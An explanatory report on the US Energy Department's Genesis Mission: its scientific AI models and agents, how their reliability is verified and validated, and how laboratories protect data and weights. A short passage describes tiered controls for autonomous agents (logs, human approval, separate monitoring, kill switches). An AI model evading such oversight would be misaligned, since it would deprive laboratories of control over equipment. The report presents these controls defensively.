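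Teaching a language model to do scientific work takes a lot of experts' time. For Genesis-Science-1, a model it announced in August 2026, the Department of Energy asked outside groups for worked examples by experts, complete research tasks, tests that check the answers, and scoring guides. Selected contributors of text and code had two weeks between the application deadline and delivery, so only groups whose material was nearly ready could take part in the first round.

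### Connecting it to simulators and instruments

An agent can use the finished model as one tool among several. Suppose the engineer asks for an alloy that will stay tough for thirty years. The agent searches old reports, proposes a thousand candidates and uses the reactor model to discard most of them. It then runs a slow, detailed simulation of the best ten and asks a person to approve irradiation tests of two.

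The Genesis Mission's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026) reports that builders of Genesis agents have recommended four levels of autonomy, with stricter controls at each. An agent that only searches the literature should have activity logs and a spending cap. For one that runs a series of simulations, a person should also review its plan and approve costly steps. A workflow that runs repeatedly should use fixed software versions and pass regular tests. An agent that controls physical equipment should follow a fixed protocol, with minimal access rights, separate monitoring and a kill switch. A laboratory has to build these controls itself.

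Agents also use a lot of computing after training, because they call language models repeatedly. One ModCon run used 2,048 of Aurora's nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) for 35 minutes, or about 1,200 node-hours, to process 1.4 billion tokens with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta.

### Four kinds of model

**Language models adapted to science.** Argonne began AuroraGPT in 2023 to build a scientific assistant, training it on general text and code as well as scientific papers. Intel, which helped build Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, described a trillion-parameter model that year, but early AuroraGPT models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models of the time. AuroraGPT is not among the 14 model teams that ModCon listed in April 2026, but Rick Stevens, who led it, now directs ModCon. The project's most lasting result may be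 that it taught people to train large models on Aurora.

MAG-GPT, a newer system, combines language models with retrieval to help design magnets that need fewer rare-earth elements. Its developers report that it makes targeted searches for materials over 100 times faster. That figure measures how quickly it finds candidates, not how many of them make good magnets.

**Models of physical fields.** Argonne's weather model AERIS has versions with 1.3 billion to 80 billion parameters. Argonne and its partners trained it on ERA5, a European reconstruction of past global weather. In results from 2025, it beat the European weather centre's main ensemble forecast, and its simulated weather stayed physically plausible for 90 days. This does not mean it accurately predicted the weather that far ahead.

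Fusion researchers use similar models as "surrogates", which are fast substitutes for slow simulations. The Department of Energy's Darío Gil said on POWER magazine's podcast that surrogates can run thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the simulations they are trained on. They also reproduce any errors in those simulations.

**Models of molecules and materials.** Meta trained a family of models called UMA on about 500 million structures from Open Molecules 2025 and other collections. One version has 1.4 billion parameters. Meta reported in 2025 that a single UMA model, without fine-tuning, performed as well as or better than specialist models on a range of chemistry and materials tests. The laboratory's main contribution to UMA was data.

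**Agents that plan and run experiments.** Berkeley Lab developed Osprey to help operators run particle accelerators. Operators can ask it in ordinary language about an accelerator's huge number of settings and sensor readings. Osprey runs on existing language models, so it has no model size or training data of its own. Laboratories have installed it at eight facilities, and its developers report that operators get answers over 100 times faster for some important tasks. A better test of its value would be whether the accelerators lose less time to faults.

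Agents can also direct robots. In a project on separating rare-earth elements, an automated laboratory completed 180 tests in 48 hours, and AI cut the experimental effort by more than 40%.

### What ModCon and the American Science Cloud deliver

ModCon develops methods and software, and the American Science Cloud gives users access to them, along with data and computers. The reactor team would use ModCon's tools to clean its records and evaluate its model, and would use the Science Cloud to find other datasets and get time on a supercomputer.

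ModCon's four core teams cover shared AI software, good practice in scientific workflows, data standards, and agreements with companies. Argonne leads the consortium, and all 17 laboratories take part. By April 2026 the consortium had collected more than 330 "cards" that describe existing models and agents, so the reactor team could check whether another laboratory had already built something similar. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* page justifies the work by arguing that companies are unlikely to do it with the breadth, openness and assurance that the department's science needs. This argument is most convincing for narrow subjects such as irradiated steel, which have few paying customers.

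The American Science Cloud, which Oak Ridge leads, connects computers and data stores that stay at their own laboratories. Before it existed, scientists faced dozens of different login systems and interfaces, according to Inder Monga, the project's deputy leader, in ESnet's *Q&A* (2026). In May 2026 users could search a central data register, move files, send jobs to three supercomputing centres and use commercial models through the Model Access Gateway. Only Energy Department laboratories had access at the time, according to Childers (2026) in *Intro to AmSC for HEP*. The July 2026 awards opened the platform to all participating institutions, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*.

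### What "self-improving" and "Super Intelligence" mean here

ModCon's official purpose is to build "self-improving" AI models. The Department of Energy (2025) used the term in a request for information about a project that Congress called for in the 2025 reconciliation law. ModCon uses it to mean something much more modest than an AI system that redesigns itself to become steadily more intelligent.

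Its software, called APEIRON, detects "drift", when new measurements no longer match a model's predictions, and then retrains the model on the new data. If a reactor operator started using a different steel, for instance, APEIRON could detect that the reactor model's errors were growing and start an update. Retraining keeps a model current, but it can also make the model worse if a faulty sensor caused the mismatch, so somebody needs to check the new data first.

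The Department of Energy now calls AI "Super Intelligence", following President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the existing legal meaning of the old one, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The term usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but the department's *What is Super Intelligence?* page defines it as a broad area that includes machines able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The reactor model would meet this definition even if it only predicted the toughness of steel.

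The 12 larger October 2026 awards for "Super Intelligence for science", worth $159 million, include:

- a digital twin (a continually updated computer model) of a fusion machine, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems;
- a fivefold expansion of the database of RNA structures, to train models that help engineer crops and microbes;
- agents that map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy;
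- tools for designing enzymes, and microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold;
- a shared system for running particle accelerators, led by Berkeley Lab.

Universities lead at least six of the 12. A count of "AI" money can mislead because much of the work in a project like the RNA one is producing data that biologists could use without any AI.

### What the laboratories had released by late 2026

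| Product | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Agent Skills | Instructions and workflows for AI coding tools | Free to the public since October 2026 |
| LUMINA | Foundation model for electricity grids | Open source |
| APEIRON | ModCon's software for updating models | Built by April 2026, with large-scale use still in preparation |
| Model Access Gateway | Access to commercial models | Available to approved users |
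| AmSC Inference Engine | Planned Science Cloud service | Listed as a "placeholder" in July 2026 |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Open-weight model for scientific work | Announced in August 2026, with data collection under way |

Genesis Agent Skills was the first set of resources the department released through ModCon and the Science Cloud together, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). Ten laboratories contributed to it. A "skill" is a package of instructions that a coding assistant loads when a task calls for it. If the reactor team asks its assistant to check the safety of the team's code, the assistant can follow a procedure that laboratory experts wrote. Other skills cover data governance and how to test, monitor and coordinate agents.

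The package contains skills that the laboratories wrote for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in an open format that other assistants can also use. It contains no new AI model. The first joint release thus made companies' models more useful to scientists, which is a reasonable use of the laboratories' expertise.

The American Science Cloud's own product catalogue is less complete, and its entry for the *AmSC Inference Engine* had no description in July. However, Argonne already ran a service that let scientists at several laboratories use AI models on Argonne's computers. The service grew out of a 2025 paper about avoiding dependence on commercial clouds, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026).

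### Building a model or adapting a commercial one

A laboratory that builds its own model controls the training data, can inspect the model and can keep it unchanged for as long as it likes. It also has to pay for the computing and find people who can train large models. Adapting a commercial model is faster and lets the laboratory use work it could not afford to repeat. But the company may withdraw or change the model, and the laboratory may not be allowed to send it sensitive data.

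Engineers who use the reactor model to approve a part for thirty years of service may need to rerun the same version decades later to find out why a prediction was wrong. They could not do that with a commercial model that its maker had retired.

Open-weight models are a compromise because anyone can download the weights, so a laboratory can start with a company's work and then run and adapt its own copy. The Department of Energy is developing Genesis-Science-1 with Arcee AI, an American company whose largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters. The new model will be trained on reconstructed research tasks, including old code, partial results and failed runs. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* page acknowledges that open-weight models still need permissions, testing and audit logs. A laboratory that runs the model on its own computers has to provide all of these itself.

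Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer models to the Mission, while NVIDIA and AMD supply processors. ModCon has prepared standard agreements for open projects and for those with restricted data, so each laboratory doesn't have to negotiate its own. Teams usually keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk.

The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* that the best way to build scientific models is to fine-tune a language or reasoning model. This approach fits work that involves reading, programming and planning. It fits less well when the main input is a mesh or a plasma measurement, because a text model first needs a way to take in those data.

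The funding rules may lead some teams to build more than they need. The Genesis Mission slides tell applicants that off-the-shelf tools without innovation will not win an award, and give "Apply ChatGPT to our data" as an example of a losing idea. This discourages low-effort proposals, but it might also make the cheapest solution the hardest to fund, for example if a commercial model could already extract the measurements from old reactor reports.

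### Where general models are already good enough

The laboratories now mostly rely on general models to read papers, write code and plan work. Genesis agents run on the best reasoning models from American companies, while the laboratories train specialised models on their own simulations and experiments, according to the Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team*. ModCon's data-cleaning toolkit works with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, among others. A system for exploring huge simulations of the universe uses commercial reasoning models to plan the analysis and specialised models for parts of the science. Its developers report that it speeds up analysis about tenfold and has produced new scientific insights.

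These choices suggest that general models match or beat what the laboratories could build for such tasks, but a direct comparison would be stronger evidence, because a team might choose a commercial model for convenience. ModCon's planned leaderboard will only partly help with such a comparison, because it tests language models on coding and physics problems and simulation surrogates on different tasks.

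Specialised models still have a clear advantage when a task needs thousands of fast numerical predictions. On one graphics processor, LUMINA checked about 42,900 possible grid failures in five minutes, while a conventional solver checked about 30. The failures LUMINA checked accounted for over 99% of the estimated risk of an outage, while those the solver checked accounted for 0.5%. These percentages measure how much of the risk each method had time to examine. They do not measure LUMINA's accuracy, so operators then run a full physics simulation of the most dangerous cases.

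The reactor team would probably use a general model to read the old reports and write most of the training code, and a specialised model to estimate the toughness of ten thousand alloys.

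## How a scientific model is shown to be reliable

Before engineers rely on the reactor model, the laboratory has to find out how accurate it is and under what conditions. People who build physics simulations have long divided this work into three parts. Verification checks that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. Validation checks that the results match the real world closely enough for the intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong a prediction might be. Each part is harder for a learned model, which learns from data and may contain no equations that a physicist would recognise.

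### Verification: is the computation right?

To verify a conventional simulation of how heat spreads through a reactor part, a programmer can invent a temperature pattern, work out which heat source would produce it, and give that source to the program. If the result is not close to the invented pattern, the program probably contains a mistake. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, call this the method of manufactured solutions.

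The program divides the part into small cells. In theory, the error is roughly *C* × *h*ᵖ, where *h* is the cell width, *C* is a constant and *p* depends on the numerical method. With *p* = 2, halving the cell width should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the code has a bug or the cells are still too large for the formula to hold.

Nobody knows the exact solution for a real part, so engineers compare two runs. For example, a simulation might give 610 degrees with coarse cells and 601 degrees with cells half as wide. If *p* = 2, the error in the finer run is about a third of the difference, or 3 degrees, so the exact solution of the equations is near 598 degrees.

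A neural network has no equivalent of cell width. More parameters or more data usually reduce the error, but theory rarely predicts by how much, and the error often levels off because training has settled on a mediocre set of parameters. Training also starts from random parameter values, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If the reactor model does badly, the team may not be able to tell whether the cause is a bug, too little data or unlucky starting values.

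Jakeman and colleagues recommend training the model several times, on different samples of the data and from different random starts, and reporting how much the error varies. They also suggest generating artificial data from a model with known parameters and checking whether training recovers them. A few simpler kinds of learned model, such as Gaussian processes, have a theory of convergence and can be tested more strictly.

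Agents add a further difficulty because they choose the method as well as carry it out. *gwBenchmarks* (2026) examined 13 agent set-ups on eight problems in gravitational-wave astronomy. Some agents chose the wrong method, made a wrong physical assumption or tested their own work badly. These mistakes are much harder to notice than a coding error that stops the program, because the code can still run and produce results that look plausible.

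### Validation: does it match the world?

Validating a model requires measurements that were not used to build it. Engineers often adjust a simulation's uncertain inputs until its output fits some measurements, a step called calibration. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that they cannot then use that fit as evidence that the simulation is right.

Jakeman and colleagues illustrate the sequence with a glacier in Greenland. A scientist might calibrate a model of the glacier on how fast its surface moves, validate it on how fast its edge retreated over the past decade, and then use it to predict how much ice the glacier will lose by 2100. Measurements become scarcer at each step, and none exist for the last. The reactor team may similarly have millions of simulated results, a few hundred irradiation tests, and no sample of the new alloy that has spent thirty years in a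 reactor.

A physics simulation has some basis for predictions beyond its measurements, because laws such as conservation of energy also hold for an untested alloy. A learned model relies only on patterns that may not hold outside its training data. Its developers therefore have to validate the data as well as the model, by checking whether the data represent the conditions in which engineers will use the model.

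A model trained on simulations can be wrong because it differs from the simulation or because the simulation differs from reality. Many materials models are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the forces between atoms. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* notes that these models reproduce the flaws of those calculations, so their error bars show the likely distance from the calculation and not from the real material. Training can average out random numerical noise in the calculations, but it cannot average out the error if every calculation is wrong in the same direction. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) reports some cases where a model was more accurate than its reference data because of this averaging, so the review's claim that such models can never be more accurate than their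 reference data is slightly too strong.

### Uncertainty quantification: how wrong might it be?

For a physics simulation, engineers assign a plausible range to each input they do not know exactly, such as the neutron dose or the metal's conductivity. They run the simulation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and the spread of the results shows how much the uncertain inputs matter. Missing physics is harder to account for, because if the equations leave out a process that makes steel brittle, no choice of inputs will represent it.

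A learned model has all these uncertainties and two more, because it was trained on a finite sample of data and its training may have stopped at a poor solution. It can also have the wrong structure, so that no setting of its parameters fits all the data, and collecting more tests would not solve this. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) argues that for many models of atomic forces, wrong structure now matters more than a lack of data.

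According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025), the use of machine learning in nuclear engineering has often outpaced formal understanding of the methods, and uncertainty quantification is important but underrated.

### Testing on data the model has not seen

The simplest test of the reactor model is to set aside some irradiation tests before training and compare the model's predictions with them afterwards. A common score is the root mean square error:

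RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) × Σ(*ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² ]

Here *ŷᵢ* is the predicted toughness of sample *i*, *yᵢ* is the measured toughness and *n* is the number of samples. The score estimates the typical error on new samples of the same kind.

The way the team chooses test samples strongly affects the score. If the team picks them at random, pieces of one batch of steel may end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well by recognising the batch. A stricter test, called an out-of-distribution test, holds out a whole group, such as every result from one reactor or every alloy with more than 20% nickel. This comes closer to what happens when an engineer asks about something new, but it is evidence only about the change the team tried. A model that predicts well for high-nickel alloys may still fail at a higher temperature.

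Jakeman and colleagues say that most teams verify a learned model only by scoring it on held-out data. They consider this insufficient because one score does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger model.

### Checking predictions against physical laws

Some predictions are impossible, and software can find them without any new measurements. For a model of heat flow, the check might be:

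*r* = energy in − energy out − energy stored

If *r* is far from zero, the model's output does not conserve energy. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), a study of how the Energy Department should use these models, recommends checks on conservation laws, boundary conditions and units, and on whether a model works on different meshes.

These checks take so little computation that they can be run on every prediction, including those for alloys that nobody has tested. A failed check proves that something is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that a prediction is correct. For example, a model that predicts a toughness of 90 for a part whose real toughness is 60 has broken no law of physics. Developers can also build a conservation law into the model so that its predictions always obey that law. This usually improves the model, but passing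 the check for that law then shows only that the developers wrote the code correctly.

There are few exact laws for checking predictions of brittleness. More neutrons usually make steel less tough, so a prediction that they make it tougher is worth checking. But heat can repair some of the damage, so a rule that rejected every such prediction would reject some correct ones.

### Comparing several models

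The reactor team could train ten models from different random starts and see how far they disagree. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of uncertainty:

*σ*² = (1/*M*) × Σ(*ŷ*⁽ᵐ⁾ − *ȳ*)²

*M* is the number of models, *ŷ*⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of model *m* and *ȳ* is the average prediction. This group of models is called an ensemble. If the ten predictions for an alloy range from 40 to 110, the engineer should not rely on their average.

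Agreement among the ten models is weaker evidence that a prediction is right than disagreement is that it is wrong. All ten learned from the same records, so errors from a faulty thermometer would affect all their predictions. There is also no mathematical guarantee that the true value lies within the spread of those predictions. Ensembles did well in every comparison in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023), but the paper cites earlier work showing that they are less reliable at detecting inputs from outside the training data, which is when the engineer most needs a warning.

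Training ten copies of a large foundation model also takes a lot of computing. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potential Foundation Models* (Bilbrey, Firoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) that takes less. The researchers made an ensemble by retraining only the final layers of MACE-MP-0, a foundation model of atomic forces, several times. They also built a version that predicts an upper and a lower value instead of a single number. The ensemble reflected uncertainty in the model, while the upper and lower values reflected uncertainty in the training data. PNNL (2025) says its method can identify predictions outside the limits of the model's training. The 2023 comparison is a reason to test that claim separately for each new kind of material.

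### Conformal prediction

An uncertainty estimate is a prediction, so a team can check it against measurements. If the reactor model gives 90% intervals, about 90% of the measured values should fall inside them. Such intervals are "well calibrated", which is a different use of the word from calibrating a simulation, where it means adjusting the inputs.

Conformal prediction is a way to build intervals with this property from any model, however bad. The team measures the model's error on *n* samples that it did not use for training. For a target coverage of 1 − *α*, it sorts the errors by size, ignoring their signs, and takes the one ranked

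*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. That error, *q*, becomes the half-width of every interval, so the model reports *ŷ* ± *q*.

With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, *k* = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest error is 12 units of toughness. If the model predicts 100 for a new alloy, the interval runs from 88 to 112.

The proof works by ranking the new alloy's unknown error together with the 99 known ones, from smallest to largest. If the new alloy is the same kind of case as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest known error, in which case the true toughness lies inside the interval. The proof assumes nothing about the model or the distribution of the errors, but it does require the cases to be "exchangeable", meaning that their order carries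 no information and the new one could as easily have been among the 99.

The guarantee has limits even when that assumption holds:

- **It is an average over calibration sets.** Another 99 samples would have given a different half-width. With this many, the true coverage will be between about 85% and 94% nine times out of ten.
- **It is also an average over alloys.** If nine questions in ten are about common steels, the intervals could contain the true value for 94% of those and for only half of the rest, and the overall figure would still be about 90%.
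- **High confidence needs many tests.** For a 99% target, 99 samples are just enough, and the half-width is the largest error of all. For 99.9% the team needs at least 999 samples, which is a lot of irradiated steel.

A common refinement divides each error by the model's uncertainty estimate before sorting, so that intervals are wider where the estimated uncertainty is higher. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes this method and a version that calibrates each class of material separately. Separate calibration helps with rare alloys but requires tests for each class.

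### Why the guarantee lapses for a new material

If the 99 samples were all common stainless steels and the engineer asks about an alloy with far more nickel, the new error is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If the model is bad at high-nickel alloys, the new error may be larger than all 99, and the interval will almost always miss the true value. The engineer can't tell this from the interval's width, because the team had already fixed it at 12 units.

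A moderate change can make the intervals much less reliable. If errors on the new alloys are typically twice as large and follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 90% interval will contain the true value only about 59% of the time.

The effect on a safety decision can be larger. If the part needs a toughness of at least 85 and the model predicts 100 ± 12, an engineer who assumes the errors follow a bell curve would put the chance of falling short at 2%. If the errors are actually twice as large, the chance is 15%.

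*SteelAgent* (2026) measured the problem on the tensile strength of steel, using 90% intervals from a form of conformal prediction. When its developers held out one entire data source, only 37.6% of the measured strengths fell inside the intervals, compared with 91.0% in the most favourable test. The average width of the intervals stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals across the tests, so it would have given an engineer little sign that the intervals had become less reliable. These tests used existing records of ordinary steel, and irradiated steel in a new reactor would probably be a harder case.

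Mathematicians can bound the loss of coverage if they know how much the new cases differ from the old ones. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives one such bound, under which coverage falls by at most *ε*, the distance between the old and new populations on a scale from 0 to 1. If *ε* is 0.2, a 90% interval still has at least roughly 70% coverage. But if the calibration set contains no high-nickel alloys and all the new cases are high-nickel, *ε* is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. Coverage in the paper's experiments stayed above the bound, so the bound may be pessimistic, but a team cannot know in advance whether it is for a new alloy.

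Another approach is to give more weight to the calibration samples that most resemble the new case. *KMM-CP* (2026) does this for small molecules and makes no prediction when it finds too few similar samples. This made its coverage more reliable but left fewer molecules with predictions. For the reactor model, withholding a prediction would often be right, and the laboratory could use the list of alloys without predictions to decide what to irradiate next.

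### What laboratories have measured

*Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials* (Wimer, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of neural network that predict energies and atomic forces, using data for seven elements. Working at Lawrence Livermore and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), the team trained 16,250 networks while searching for good settings, then compared the best of each kind. One method was an ensemble of the ten best ordinary networks. Others used a single network that outputs its own uncertainty with each prediction, and needed about a tenth as much computing.

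The ensembles' estimates of their own errors were consistently too low. The single networks' estimates were better balanced where there was plenty of training data, but far too high where there was little. This was clearest in the carbon data, because they covered 17 kinds of structure and some had very few examples. There the single networks' uncertainty estimates were three to five times worse than the ensemble's.

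The ensemble's fault, understating error, is more dangerous for a reactor engineer because it may leave a brittle part in service, whereas overstating error leads to extra tests or replacing a part too early. No method performed best on every measure, so a laboratory cannot choose one from the literature and assume that it will work on its own material.

The study probably understates the difficulty in practice. Its test data came from the same collections as its training data, so even the rare carbon structures were not entirely new to the networks. Its score is also imperfect:

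RMSCE = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*σᵢ* − |*ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*|)² ]

This measure compares each stated uncertainty, *σᵢ*, with the actual size of the error. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not score zero, because individual errors vary around their typical size. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model scores best when its stated uncertainty is about 80% of the correct value, so the measure slightly favours overconfidence. Wimer and colleagues also plotted whether each method overestimated or underestimated the uncertainty, and those plots are better evidence.

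Language models need other tests, because their answers are text. Herron, Yin and Wang (2025), in *SciTrust 2.0*, tested seven of them at Oak Ridge, including the laboratory's own FORGE-L, a 25.6-billion-parameter model trained on more than 200 million scientific articles. They used standard multiple-choice tests and wrote about 500 open questions in each of four sciences, with help from GPT-4o. To measure robustness, they altered letters, words or sentences without changing the meaning, and recorded how far the scores fell. (They also tested for weapons-related knowledge, a separate subject.)

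The general commercial models mostly beat the scientific ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% and FORGE-L scored 11%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so FORGE-L was probably failing to answer in the expected format. Given two worked examples, it scored 22%, still no better than chance. On an easier test, Meta's Llama 4 Scout rose from 31% to 97% when given worked examples. Scores without examples therefore measure how well a model follows the answer format as well as its knowledge of science.

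FORGE-L was the most robust of the scientific models when the multiple-choice questions changed, but it scored near chance to begin with, so its accuracy could not fall much. Robustness figures are therefore meaningful only alongside the original accuracy.

Herron and colleagues also used two automatic detectors to look for false statements in the open answers. The results for chemistry were:

| Model | Flagged by SelfCheckNLI | Flagged by Lynx-8B |
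|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 61% |
| FORGE-L | 45% | 86% |

SelfCheckNLI checks a model's repeated answers to the same question for contradictions, so it misses a mistake that the model makes every time. Lynx-8B compares each answer with a reference answer and may flag a true statement that the reference omits. Both detectors rank o4-mini best, but their results for Claude differ so much that neither figure is a usable error rate.

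All seven models are now old, and current commercial models would do far better on these questions. But the study still shows that training on scientific papers does not by itself make a language model reliable about science. It also shows that results can depend heavily on the evaluator. GPT-4o helped write the questions, supplied the reference answers and graded the responses, which may have favoured o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

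### What the National Academies recommended

The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, announced their report on foundation models in December 2025, a few weeks after the order that created the Genesis Mission. The report supports building the models, preferably combined with conventional simulations. Its main conclusion on reliability is that the established methods for showing that simulations are reliable do not transfer directly to foundation models, and that no equivalent methods exist for these models.

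The National Academies recommend that the Energy Department lead the development of new methods for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The department should also collect data specifically for validation, and "establish and enforce" standard protocols for training, documenting and reproducing models. When it works with companies, the partners should agree on how to test the models, because secret weights and restricted data often prevent thorough testing. The National Academies also expect these models to require more physical experiments, and different kinds of them, so AI may not save money on experiments.

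The report's chapter on reliability sets out stricter requirements for riskier uses:

| Use | Evidence the model should have |
|---|---|
| Exploratory science | Repeatable results and checks against physics |
| Regulatory decisions | Full records of data and training, and validated uncertainty estimates |
| Control of equipment | Guaranteed response times, tests on real hardware and a safe fallback |

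A model that suggests alloys for testing belongs in the top row. If an operator uses the same model to justify keeping a part in service, it moves to the middle row, even though the software is unchanged. The National Academies consider foundation models suitable now for exploration, for advice and as fast substitutes for simulations. They say uses in control, protection or licensing should wait until the department has suitable standards.

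A model that will control equipment should first run against a simulator, then on the real control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and operators record its decisions without acting on them. The laboratory should decide what counts as a pass before testing begins. If the model or its data later changes, the model must qualify again.

This last rule fits badly with "self-improving" models, such as those that ModCon's APEIRON software retrains, because a control model would have to be retested after each update. Retesting could remove much of the benefit of fast retraining, but without it an operator might be relying on an untested version.

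The Academies recommend that uncertainty estimates have coverage guarantees calibrated on data like those the department will use. This works for a steel that the laboratories have tested many times, but not for a new alloy, which has no such data. The report's other proposals, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back on a safe alternative, are more important for new alloys.

### Do laboratory experiments catch the errors anyway?

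Scientists sometimes argue that a model's mistakes do little harm because experiments will expose them. The National Academies give this argument some support, calling physical experiments "the only definitive test" of a prediction. If the reactor model recommends a bad alloy and the laboratory irradiates a sample, the sample turns brittle and the laboratory loses only time and money.

The argument holds when the test is quick and affordable, comes before anyone relies on the prediction, and reproduces the conditions of use. Much of the Genesis Mission's work on materials and enzymes fits this description. It also helps if the experimenters are independent of the model, because an AI agent that designs, runs and interprets an experiment can make the same wrong assumption at every stage.

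Follow-up tests are less likely to catch a model's mistakes about the candidates it rejects. In one project described by the National Academies, Microsoft researchers screened over 30 million hypothetical compounds for use in batteries. No laboratory could make more than a tiny fraction of them. If a model wrongly rejects the best candidate, no experiment follows to reveal the mistake. Power-grid operators have a similar problem with LUMINA. They run the full simulation on the cases it ranks as most dangerous, which will not reveal a dangerous failure that it ranked as harmless.

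Choosing the candidates with the highest predicted scores also makes them look better than they are. Suppose ten thousand alloys are equally tough and the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 units. The top-ranked alloy will appear almost 40 units tougher than it is, because it is the one whose toughness the model overestimates most. An experiment will reveal the error, but the team should expect its top candidates to test worse than predicted even if the model is accurate on average.

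A laboratory can check the alloys a model rejected by testing a random sample of them. If it tests 30 and none is good, it can be 95% confident that no more than about one in ten of the rejected alloys is good. Among 10,000 rejected alloys, that could still leave nearly a thousand good ones, so a small sample shows only whether the model is failing badly. These tests are also hard to justify to a manager, because the model predicts that every alloy in the sample will fail.

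The argument for a model's reliability is weakest where no experiment can give a timely answer, such as whether a reactor part will last thirty years. Engineers can irradiate a sample faster in a research reactor, but damage that builds up quickly can differ from damage that builds up slowly. Operators of many existing reactors therefore keep samples of the vessel's steel inside the reactor, close to the fuel, where they usually age faster than the vessel, and remove some for testing every few years. Testing samples like these could reveal an error in the reactor model before the part fails, if someone installs them when the reactor starts and pays for the tests decades later.

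## How laboratories protect models, data and AI agents

The reactor model can be wrong by accident or because somebody has tampered with it. An adversary might also want to steal the irradiation records, copy the finished model or take over the equipment connected to it. Laboratories have some defence against each of these, but most defences slow the research, cost money or make the model less accurate.

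### Stealing the data

Laboratories protect sensitive records with encryption and limits on who may log in. A model trained on those records can also leak them, because neural networks can memorise parts of their training data. Someone who has permission only to query a reactor model might still get it to reproduce the recipe of a secret alloy.

Federated learning is a partial defence. Several laboratories train a model together without pooling their data: each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server averages them, usually giving more influence to the laboratory with more data:

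*w* = Σ (*nₖ* / *n*) × *wₖ*

Here *wₖ* stands for the weights from laboratory *k*, *nₖ* is the size of its dataset and *n* is the total size of all the datasets. The server sends *w* back to every laboratory, and the next round begins.

Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have built a prototype language model called Chandler in this way, with money from NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). The three laboratories needed a formal agreement even to exchange the model's weights.

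*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports some drawbacks of federated training. In a trial on 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers, an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 hours to train on all the papers together and 28 hours when the papers were split among the three laboratories. Sandia needed only 15 hours to train on its own third. Some of the extra time was spent queuing for supercomputers, and some presumably on moving weights and waiting for the other sites. All three laboratories must stay synchronised throughout, which causes training failures at large scale. In August 2026 the team had not finished its federated run of a 70-billion-parameter model, but was adapting the method for Genesis models that solve physical equations.

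Keeping the data at home does not stop the shared model from memorising them, and the Chandler team still lists this as a problem to work on. A stronger defence is differential privacy, in which the computer adds random noise during training so that no participant's data has much effect on the result. Formally, a training method *M* must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

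for every set of possible models *S* and every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one participant's data. With *ε* = 0.1, including that participant changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%, apart from *δ*, a very small allowance for exceptions. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

In federated AI, the participant with the strictest privacy rules normally determines how much noise is added to protect everyone's data. Researchers at Oak Ridge and Argonne group participants by how much privacy they need, so those with looser rules can use less noise. They report better accuracy than existing methods for the same privacy guarantees, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research boosts privacy, security in federated AI*. The method probably suits a federation of fifty universities better than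 one of three weapons laboratories, because hiding whether Los Alamos took part would mean hiding a large share of what the model had learned.

### Copying the weights

A model's weights are stored in a file, and every laboratory in a federation has a copy, as does anyone who runs the model on their own machine. An outsider or an employee could steal a copy. At a September 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), Senator John Barrasso cited a former Google engineer charged with stealing software that ran the company's AI supercomputers.

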